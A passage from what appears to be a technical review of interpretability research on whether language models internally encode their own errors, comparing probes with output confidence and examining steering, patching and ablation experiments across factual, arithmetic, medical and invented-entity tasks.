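| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the two correct answers highest, but all six scores are below its threshold of 0.5, so it would classify every answer as wrong.

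The probe's knowledge score was on average 40 percent higher than the best output score's across the three models, with a difference of 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was the best output score in every comparison, which suggests that models can recognise some answers they would rarely write. For about 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one.

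The practical benefit was smaller. When Gekhman and colleagues selected the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy was 23.7 percent, compared with 21.2 percent for the model's standard answer and 22.3 percent for the most probable sampled answer. When they made sure the correct answer was always on the list, the probe's accuracy was 32 percent. The probe therefore cannot help with many of these questions unless someone adds the correct answer to the list.

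### Why the estimates differ

Part of the contrast comes from the units. A rise from 0.60 to 0.84 is 0.24 points, or 40 percent in relative terms. On the relative scale, the probe's advantage over the margin in the logic task is about 9 percent for the 0.6B model and 1 percent for the 4B model, and on the short maze paths it is about 20 percent. The gap for facts is still larger on average.

Of the output scores, P(True) is the closest to the YES–NO margin, but Gekhman and colleagues had the models answer A for correct and B for incorrect. Arbitrary letters reversed Qwen3-4B's margins in the logic task and may also have made P(True) less accurate. Repeating the test with YES and NO would show how much of the gap depends on the letters.

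Training gives the probe a further advantage. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the output scores involved no training. For training, they used only questions for which the model's standard answer exactly matched the database, so every correct example had the database's wording. They sampled the incorrect examples at a high temperature, which produces more unusual answers. The probe could have learned to prefer answers worded like database entries, which would help it pick out the correct answers that the researchers added. Training a classifier on only the text of the answers could test this.

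In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out this imbalance. They compared probes with the answers of two older models on three sets of questions. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were 50.4 percent correct and the probe's were 71.0 percent correct. GPT-J's accuracy is so close to chance that a threshold offset could explain it. When they trained GPT2-XL to answer the questions instead of training a probe on its hidden states, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. But this training changes the model, so it may teach the model something new as well as bring out what it already encoded.

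Liu and colleagues also found that when the probe and the model disagreed, at least one of them was usually uncertain. They conclude that the probes' advantage comes largely from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely match how often they are right.

Finally, the tasks differ in where the model gets the information it needs. In the logic task, the premises contain everything needed to judge the conclusion. To answer a question about a record label, the model has to recall a fact, and its output may reflect a strong association, such as B58 with BMW, more than the fact itself.

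### The case for a real remainder

An offset cannot explain all of the probe's advantage. In the logic task, the probe did only slightly better than the margin in the larger models, but the confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. Qwen3-4B answered 82 trials incorrectly, and the probe was right on 63 percent of them, or about 52, so it picked up some information that the model's answers did not reflect. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would also have introduced about 30 new errors, because overall accuracy would have risen only from 93.2 to 95.0 percent.

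Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, report larger gaps on some tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right option 58.8 percent of the time, while a probe did so 80.1 percent of the time. On most tests of knowledge, such as science exams, the probe beat the model by at most 0.2 points. If training on labelled questions were enough to give a probe a large advantage, we would expect a larger gap on these tests.

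However, Park and colleagues compared the probe with the model's chosen options, so an offset could still explain some of the gap. On a test of social bias, the right answer was "undetermined" for about half of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B chose it in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, and the probe chose it in 38 to 51 percent. Adding a constant to the model's score for "undetermined" might correct much of this shortfall. Training on TruthfulQA could also teach a probe to avoid popular misconceptions, whether or not the model encodes the right answer.

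They argue against a simple shift in the logits because the directions that predict the model's choice were 65 to 70 degrees away from those that directly determine the logits of the answer symbols. But they measured these angles in intermediate layers, and later layers still transform the hidden states, so a large angle there is compatible with an offset in the final logits.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that factual questions differ from reasoning questions. They trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, the model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. But models matched in being right or wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so a probe on another model's hidden states could predict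 success by detecting that other model's own chance of answering correctly.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states were about 5 percent better than the other model's at predicting whether its answer was correct, but they were no better on mathematics. The advantage grew in later layers, which is consistent with it coming from retrieving facts from memory. This makes it more plausible that hidden states contain information about factual errors that the output lacks. It does not show this, because the study compared a model's hidden states with those of other models rather than with the model's own output probabilities.

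A stronger test would rank answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and train a classifier on all the output scores using the probe's labels. If adding hidden states to the classifier's inputs still improved the ranking, neither a shared offset nor the probe's extra training could explain the gain.

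## How a model checks an answer it has already given

These comparisons do not show what a model does when someone asks it to check its own answer. The probabilities that produced the answer are of limited help, because greedy decoding has already chosen the most probable token. If a model gives 43 a probability of 0.40 after "17 + 25 =" and 42 a probability of 0.35, it writes 43, and checking the answer against the same probabilities selects 43 again.

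Kumaran and colleagues infer that a system with only this signal cannot identify its own answer as wrong, although it could still mark a low-probability answer as uncertain. Multi-token answers are an exception, because greedy decoding picks one token at a time and can miss the answer with the highest overall probability.

### First-order and second-order confidence

The argument comes from research on human decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who has to say whether something is moving left or right. The person's evidence is a number, which is positive if it favours right and negative if it favours left. Fleming and Daw compare three accounts of how the person then arrives at a level of confidence:

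- **First-order:** the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence.
- **Postdecisional:** more evidence arrives after the choice, and the person adds it to the original evidence.
- **Second-order:** confidence has its own evidence, which is only partly correlated with the evidence behind the choice. The person also treats the choice itself as a clue, as an observer would when judging someone else's decision.

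Suppose the evidence averages 1 for movement to the right and −1 for movement to the left, with a standard deviation of 1. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−2 × total evidence))

The movement is to the right, but the evidence is −0.2, so the person answers "left" with a confidence of 0.60. On the first-order account, confidence can never fall below 0.5, because the choice always follows the evidence. If further evidence of +1 arrives after the choice, the total becomes 0.8 and the probability of "left" drops to 0.17, so the person can recognise the mistake.

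Error detection is therefore evidence against the first-order account, but it does not establish the second-order one, because the postdecisional account also allows it. Fleming and Daw's simulations suggest that the two can be separated by testing whether the act of choosing affects confidence, which it should do only on the second-order account. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment in which people's confidence distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones better when they gave it after answering than before. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review the human evidence in *Metacognition in human decision-making* and conclude that confidence and error monitoring both rely on processing after the decision.

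A language model's token probabilities correspond to the evidence behind its choice of answer. The model could get further evidence from reading the finished answer, because tokens that come after it can attend to both the question and the whole answer.

### Approving correct and wrong answers

Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, in three steps:

1. The model gave a short answer without reasoning and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
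2. A new prompt showed the question and the model's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, Y or N.
3. A third prompt added this verdict and asked what the correct answer was.

Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent for the first answers to 79.2 percent for the second. Decoding was greedy, so a lucky random draw can't explain the improvement. But the first prompt had forbidden reasoning and the third did not. The second answers often included reasoning, and this extra text may account for part of the improvement.

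In the second step, the model approved 98 percent of its correct answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates two things that these figures combine. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well the verdicts distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how readily the model answers Y in general:

*d*′ = z(share of correct answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

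*c* = −½ × [z(share of correct answers approved) + z(share of wrong answers approved)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 68 percent becomes 0.47 and 98 percent becomes 2.05. The rounded figures give a *d*′ of 1.58 and a *c* of −1.26, close to the 1.67 and −1.34 that Kumaran and colleagues report. A *d*′ of 0 would mean that the verdicts were unrelated to correctness, and a negative *c* means a bias towards Y.

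With the same sensitivity and no bias, the model would approve about 80 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. It would catch far more mistakes, but because three quarters of its answers are correct, its verdicts would be right slightly less often (80 percent of the time instead of 82). Some bias toward answering Y is therefore reasonable.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed Gemma wrong answers by GPT-4o to 1,929 of the questions and attributed them to a "candidate". Gemma approved 31 percent of the plausible ones, 11 percent of the obviously wrong ones and 2 percent of the unrelated ones, compared with 59 percent of its own wrong answers to the same questions. A model's own mistakes are wrong answers that were plausible enough for it to give, so it should approve more of them even without any sign of who wrote them. The higher rate is therefore not clear evidence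 of favouritism, although it resembles the blind spot that Tsui found.

### Stated confidence and token probability

Among wrong answers, the average log probability of the answer's tokens did not predict which ones the model would approve (AUROC 0.481, where 0.5 is chance). The confidence the model had stated in the first step was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.737. A separate analysis in the appendix gives similar values of 0.530 and 0.703. Both analyses are evidence against the verdict coming from the same signal as the answer, because the token probabilities should then predict the verdict.

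This is evidence against a simple first-order account, but the postdecisional account predicts it too. It is also weak evidence about accuracy. A confidence rating and a Y/N verdict answer nearly the same question, so they are likely to agree even when both are wrong. Stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for token probability. The model's assessment of its answers therefore draws on something besides token probability, but it was no more accurate than token probability.

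Qwen2.5-7B showed a smaller difference. Among its wrong answers, stated confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.655 and token probability with 0.534. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which some models' stated confidence was near chance at identifying correct answers, while probes on the same items reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### The newline after the answer

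A model might assess its answer only when asked, or it might do so after every answer and use the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in an earlier study of Gemma 3 27B, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, using the hidden state at the newline token directly after the answer. The request for a confidence rating came later in the prompt, so it could not affect that hidden state.

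In one experiment, researchers copied the hidden state at the newline from a question with low stated confidence into the run for a question with high stated confidence. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The drop was larger than when the copied state came from another high-confidence question. That second copy is a good control because it also brings in information about an unrelated answer, but without the low confidence.

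Another experiment blocked attention between particular tokens in a short prompt. When the last token before the rating could not attend to the newline, the rating changed in up to about 21 percent of cases. When it could not attend to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10 percent of cases, no more than in a control. The model therefore seems to base its rating partly on information stored at the newline instead of assessing the answer afresh. Most ratings did not change under either block, so the information probably also reaches the last token by other routes.

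In the study of Y/N verdicts, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the newline just before the second prompt's request for a verdict. The table compares the AUROC of probes at layer 30 of 62 with that of the best combination of other measures, such as stated confidence, token probability and, where available, the Y–N logit margin.

| What the score predicts | Other measures | Probe at the newline |
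|---|---|---|
| Verdict on all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict on wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer is correct | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows show that the verdict is largely predictable before the model reads the request to give one. A classifier using only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.564, so their wording does not explain this.

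However, the probe in the first row predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the Y–N margin but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. The model approves 68 percent of wrong answers, and a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would approve them too. These two rows measure agreement with the verdict, so they do not establish Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the hidden state contains more information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence does.

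Only the last row concerns the truth of an answer. It covers 856 wrong answers that the model changed, about a third of them to the correct answer. Stated confidence and the Y–N margin barely predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did only slightly better, so a system that used it to decide when to accept a correction would make many mistakes.

For GPT-4o's wrong answers, the corresponding AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86. This task is probably easier, because Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly on its first attempt, so a probe could succeed by recognising questions that Gemma could answer.

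#### Removing and restoring the signal

To find out whether the verdict depends on the newline, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. On 1,000 questions, this reduced *d*′ from 1.17 to 0.09, so the model could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised *d*′ to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss. Restoring the token after the newline had no effect, although a probe could read the verdict there too.

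When they replaced only the newline's hidden state with an average, *d*′ changed by at most 0.06. Doing the same to the answer's last token reduced *d*′ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, *d*′ was 0.82 with only that token replaced and 0.31 with both replaced. The newline's hidden state can therefore be enough for the model's verdict, but it isn't necessary when the answer's last token is intact.

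The restored newline might carry an assessment of the answer, or only the answer itself, which later tokens could then assess. The verdict experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. The copying experiment with confidence ratings makes the first possibility more likely, because the effect depended on how confident the model had been about the copied answer.

Qwen2.5-7B showed much the same pattern, and the newline restored about 70 percent of the lost sensitivity. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma whether one sentence follows from another, and analysed only cases where the correct label was "neutral". Sensitivity was much lower on this task, at 0.53, but a probe at the newline still predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.868. A probe trained on this task worked well on trivia (0.934), but one trained on trivia did poorly on this task (0.587). The assessment therefore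 also occurs outside trivia, but the direction that represents it varies between tasks. All the answers in these experiments were short and given without reasoning. The earlier study of confidence ratings also tested a reasoning model, Magistral Small, and found similar evidence for the newline's role in most of its tests.

### Calculating correctly and approving a wrong sum

To check a trivia answer, a model has to compare it with what it remembers. It could check a sum by recalculating it, but small models that do this often don't seem to use the result. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues gave four models short solutions to word problems with single-digit additions and had them complete a statement about whether each solution was valid. Some solutions had an error in only one place, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Others repeated the error, as in "5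 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

| Model | Error only in the sum | Same error in the sum and the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The percentages show how often a model both rejected the faulty solution and accepted the same solution without the error. The maths model has the widest gap, scoring 99 percent on mismatches and 3.4 percent on repeated errors. Yet every model always gave the correct result when it had to complete the sum itself.

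The researchers traced this to the digit-matching attention heads mentioned earlier, which they call consistency heads. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits. In one of its layer 12 heads, a digit of the final answer attends strongly to the corresponding digit of the sum if the two match. With 16 in the sum and 13 in the answer, attention is high between the first digits and low between the second digits. With 16 in both places, attention is high for both pairs of digits, just as in a correct solution.

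To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers took solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of a few heads with patterns from solutions that had the error only in the sum. Changing six consistency heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B greatly improved error detection, and the other models also improved. However, the researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the result shows that the heads can control the verdict when amplified, but it may overstate their influence in normal use.

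#### Why the correct result arrives too late

The order of the layers may explain how a model can calculate a sum correctly but fail to detect that the answer it has already given is wrong. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. These models compare digits in the lower to middle layers and calculate the sum mostly in higher layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct result only in those higher layers. The heads that compare digits have already compared 16 with 16 by the time the model computes the correct sum, 13.

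Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation. It was the only one of the four models in which a probe could decode the correct result fairly well from the middle layers, and it caught more repeated errors than the others. With so few models, this could be a coincidence.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this more directly by making the result available at an earlier layer. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the wrong sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit of "16", the model is predicting the next digit, so its late hidden state probably contains the correct one, 3. This raised accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy did not fall much on solutions with an error only in the sum. Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini also improved significantly.

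The information missing from the check was therefore present elsewhere in the model. It may also have been visible in the output, because a model that predicts 3 after "5 + 8 = 1" should give 6 a high surprisal. Writing the calculation again could solve the timing problem without any intervention, because the correct result would then enter the first layer as text. This may be one reason written reasoning helps models find errors.

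These results come from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and concern inserted errors in sums between 10 and 19. Larger models may compute such sums in earlier layers or check them differently. Digit matching also has no obvious counterpart in the trivia experiments, where the prompt contains only one answer and nothing to match it against.

### Disowning a word

A model could also check whether an output was its own choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested this with Claude models. Lindsey showed them a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind and forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident.

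The model could judge "bread" to be an accident from the text alone, since the word is an odd reply to an unrelated sentence. It could also use hidden states from before the reply, which reflect what it was about to say. To separate these explanations, Lindsey added a direction representing "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens. The visible text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread.

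Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and added two controls. Inserting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the change depended on a match between the concept and the word. Inserting the right concept after the forced reply also failed to produce the effect, which suggests that the model uses hidden states from before the reply. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other Claude models tested showed it to some degree.

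The experiment shows that an earlier hidden state affects the later report, but not that this state represents an intention. The insertion could make the model represent the sentence as related to bread. The model might then recompute its likely answer, and "bread" would fit. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, which rules out a simple misreading, but the insertion could still have changed what the model associates with the sentence. Lindsey accepts that the model could be using any representation between the raw text and a finished intention.

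#### Noticing that something is unusual

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might insert a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. Without an insertion, the standard Claude models reported no inserted thoughts in 100 trials.

Detecting that something is unusual may require much less than recognising what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the effect in large open models, which could report an insertion without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect insertions accurately, but asks whether they represent their own internal state or merely respond to an irregularity and report it. A general sensitivity to irregularities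 does not easily explain the result with the disowned word, because only the matching concept had the effect.

The two Claude experiments also worked best at different depths. The insertion had its greatest effect on the disowned word just over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers, while the detection of inserted thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

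*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) finds that open models can also report that someone else wrote part of their reply, but that they make the comparison only when it is needed, immediately before the report. Gemma, by contrast, had already assessed its trivia answers before it was asked to. Evidence that a model routinely carries out one kind of check is therefore not evidence that it routinely carries out the others.

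Their work also points to a problem for experiments that insert errors into a model's own reply. Each of five large models had less spread-out next-token probabilities when reading its own replies than when reading another model's. An inserted step could therefore change a model's predictions because the model didn't write it, even if the step is correct. Inserting a correct step written by someone else would be a useful control.

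The check that Lindsey studied is also of little use against a model's own errors. A random word inserted into a model's output conflicts with what the model was about to write. But if the model itself writes "17 + 25 = 43" because 43 was its most probable continuation, the output matches what it was about to write, and a check that compares the two would not detect the error.

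## Interventions: does the model use the signal that a probe reads?

Researchers test whether a model's later layers use the signal a probe reads by changing hidden states while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. For example, Kumaran and colleagues restored one hidden state and recovered most of Gemma's ability to judge its own answers. Other groups have tried to use a probe's signal to improve answers, usually with little success, and some conclude that models encode information about errors but can't use it. How strongly these failures support that conclusion depends on how the researchers intervened.

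### Steering, patching and ablation

Steering adds a chosen direction, *d*, to a hidden state, *h*, with a strength α:

new state = *h* + α*d*

In the two-number example, adding (0, 2) turns the faulty state, (100, −1), into the clean one, (100, 1). If the model uses the second number to detect errors, it should now respond as if the text were clean.

Researchers can use activation patching without knowing which direction matters, but the hidden state they copy from one run into the other also carries everything else that differs between the runs.

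Ablation removes part of the computation. Researchers can set the output of an attention head or feed-forward block to zero, or replace it with an average from other texts. They can also remove a single direction:

new state = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

Here *d* has length 1, and *h* · *d* measures how far the state extends along it. Setting the second number to zero this way would turn both states in the example into (100, 0). Steering and patching test whether changing a signal is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the model can produce the same output without it.

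Any sufficiently large change will disrupt a model, so a changed output proves little without controls:

- **Random directions of the same size.** If they change as many answers, the chosen direction has no special role.
- **Damage to correct answers.** An intervention that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others has merely shaken the model up. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) therefore counts both improved and worsened problems.
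- **Effects on unrelated text.** A direction may seem to work better only because it disturbs the model more.

To control for the last of these, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure how much steering changes the next-token probabilities after neutral sentences:

side effect = average of Σ *p*(token) × ln(*p*(token) ÷ *q*(token))

The probabilities are *p* without steering and *q* with it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is 0 if steering changes nothing. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions only at strengths that produce the same side effect.

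### Why a failed intervention proves less than a successful one

If shifting a model's activations along a direction changes the output as predicted, and shifting them along random directions does not, the output can depend on something along that direction. A failed intervention is harder to interpret because the model may not use the signal, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, token, strength or direction.

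The best direction in the hidden state for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are on average 10 and 1 higher in faulty texts than in clean ones, and vary independently within each group with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Both numbers then separate the groups equally well. The best linear probe weights each number by its average difference divided by its variance, which gives 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 for the first and 1 ÷ 1 = 1 for the second.

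The probe's direction is therefore (0.1, 1), while the average difference between the groups is (10, 1). The angle between them is about 79 degrees (cosine 0.20). Steering along the probe's direction hardly changes the first number, so it will have little effect if the model relies mainly on that number.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions between these two extremes in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property (truthfulness or sentiment). A failure to steer with a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal that the probe reads.

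The average difference does not always work either. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to improve answers to logic problems, including the probe's weights and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently improved the answers. One intervention, trained by reinforcement learning, earned a higher reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

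The timing of steering may also matter, because a solution can be correct for many steps before it goes wrong, and steering throughout may spoil the correct steps. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) steers only when a monitor detects a drift towards an error, and it outperformed constant steering on reasoning benchmarks.

Phan and colleagues report a more positive result for error detection itself. Adding what they call a critique vector made the models about 5 percentage points more accurate at detecting errors in solutions on one benchmark, and subtracting it made them less accurate. General disruption would not easily produce these opposite effects. However, adding the vector also slightly lowered accuracy on error-free solutions, so part of the gain may come from the models reporting errors more readily.

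### Four attempts to repair mathematical solutions

Yuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B calculate how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. The model correctly calculated 260 litres a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The probe gave this solution a 93 percent chance of being wrong, while the model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. The model's average confidence rating was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

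These ratings were nearly all high, but they still separated wrong solutions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.67. They therefore contained some information, as did the logit margins of the model that always answered YES. The high ratings do not show that the model was concealing its errors.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the probe's signal to improve accuracy in four ways.

| Attempted repair | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
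|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's error direction, best strength | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Choose among 12 solutions by probe score, compared with a random choice | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Ask for a second attempt at every problem | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Replace a hidden state with one from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The results show that the probe was of little use for repair, but each attempt could have failed even if the model uses information about its errors.

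#### A signal about the problem

Choosing among 12 solutions tests how well the probe can compare answers to the same problem. In all six tests, with 3, 8 or 12 solutions, the probe did about as well as a random choice. Yet at least one of the 12 solutions was correct for about 90 percent of the problems, and a majority vote reached 75 percent in both models. A probe that mainly recognises hard problems would fail like this, because all the candidates answer the same problem.

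Yuan and colleagues also compared probe scores for correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below the 0.95 the probe reached across different problems. For Qwen2.5-14B, the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. For a reasoning model, correct solutions scored higher, although only 14 problems had both correct and wrong solutions.

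The prediction from the first step points to the same explanation. On the 89 solutions tested, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.80 from the complete text, so reading the rest of a solution, including any error, added almost nothing. A classifier that used only the words of the first step reached 0.59, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence of concealment. But the hidden state also contains information about the problem, which that classifier did not read.

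#### Repairs that could not have worked

When Yuan and colleagues asked for a second attempt only on answers they already knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 percentage point. A perfect detector would have picked out the same answers, so no error signal could have raised accuracy more with this method.

The patching experiment copied hidden states from a correct solution into a wrong one for the same problem. Two solutions usually differ in wording and length, so the copied state may belong to a different part of the calculation. Replacing the state entirely lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to 35 percent, and mixing the two states equally lowered it to 0. Mixing did more damage even though it kept half of the original state, which suggests that it disrupted the computation in general. A useful control would copy a state from another wrong solution. If that did as much damage, the drop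 in accuracy would not be evidence about error signals. Kumaran and colleagues avoided the mismatch by restoring states that came from the same text.

On the patching problems, however, removing the probe's error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 15 problems, so the gain would be two problems. Neither this gain nor the small changes in the main steering test can show whether the direction matters without a comparison with random directions.

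The steering method had other weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues multiplied the component along the error direction by a strength of up to 8 before subtracting it. A strength of 1 is enough to remove the component. At a strength of 2, the component is reversed, so a state one unit towards "correct" ends up one unit towards "error". They also trained the probe on standardised hidden states, while their simplified public code applies its weights to the original states. If the full experiment did the same, it did not remove exactly the direction that the probe reads. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was also fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.74 on new problems.

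### Missed hazards in medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient messages and notes and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Physicians judged that 144 did. Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of these, a sensitivity of 45 percent, while a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

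#### What the 53 points compare

The 53.1-point gap is between the probe's AUROC (98.2) and the model's sensitivity (45.1), but sensitivity, unlike AUROC, also depends on how readily the model gives a warning. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe was right in 96 percent of cases and the model in 70 percent, a gap of 26 points. The model's accuracy is higher than its sensitivity because it correctly passed 216 of the 256 harmless cases.

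The method of scoring replies also inflated the gap. A program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor". But in the prompt, a care coordinator had shared the message, so replies often referred to the patient in the third person, as in "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and the program missed them. With a refined program, sensitivity rose to 73 percent, which still left 39 missed hazards.

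The probe may partly detect who wrote each case. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A rule that labels every physician-written case as hazardous would have an AUROC of about 0.83 without any medical knowledge. The probe could also use the remaining differences in vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer measured, where the model had done little or no processing, and later layers raised it by only 0.018. Testing the probe on physician-written cases alone would show how much it depends on the source.

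#### Four methods of correction

Basu and colleagues tried four interventions to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts, which researchers can switch on or off. The other three used Qwen2.5-7B. In one, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, and fixed 20 features associated with hazards at high values. In the other two, they added the average difference between the hidden states of detected and missed hazards, at layer 22 in one and layer 23 in the other.

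| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Raising autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Difference at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | Not reported |
| Difference at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

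The first row shows why both controls are necessary. The intervention made seventeen corrections, but it also spoiled more than half of the correct detections, and random concepts corrected even more hazards. Strangely, the best result came from switching hazard concepts off.

Changing the autoencoder features did not alter any classification. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The intervention may just as well have been too weak, or may not have affected the computation that produces the classification. They could have checked for this by testing whether the same method can change the model's output in some other way.

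The differences at layers 22 and 23 gave better results. At layer 23 and strength 1, the chosen direction corrected five hazards and lost five, about the same as a random direction. At strength 5, it produced a net gain of ten, compared with a net loss of six for a random direction. This is some evidence that the direction affects the model's warnings, although the random control at strength 10 did not finish in the available computing time.

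It is less clear that the model became better at recognising hazards. The table counts corrected misses and lost detections but not new false alarms among the harmless cases, so a direction that made the model warn about everything would look like a success. The scoring problem also affects the direction itself, because about 40 of the 79 supposed misses were not misses by the refined count. The difference between "detected" and "missed" replies may therefore partly reflect how the model addressed the reader, and some corrections may only have changed "the patient's doctor" to "your doctor".

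### Detecting an invented country and refusing to answer

Questions about things that do not exist show more clearly the difference between detecting a problem and acting on it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented entities.

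The questions can partly be classified from the names alone, since the length of the name's input embedding, which is available before any computation, was enough to classify 83 percent of them correctly. But the output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model probably encodes something about how familiar an entity is.

#### The angle between two directions

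Galeone and colleagues then compared a direction for detecting invented entities with one for refusing to answer. They built both from the unembedding weights of chosen words. For the detection direction, they averaged the weights of five cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for five confident ones, such as "The". They built the refusal direction the same way, with words such as "cannot" and "Yes".

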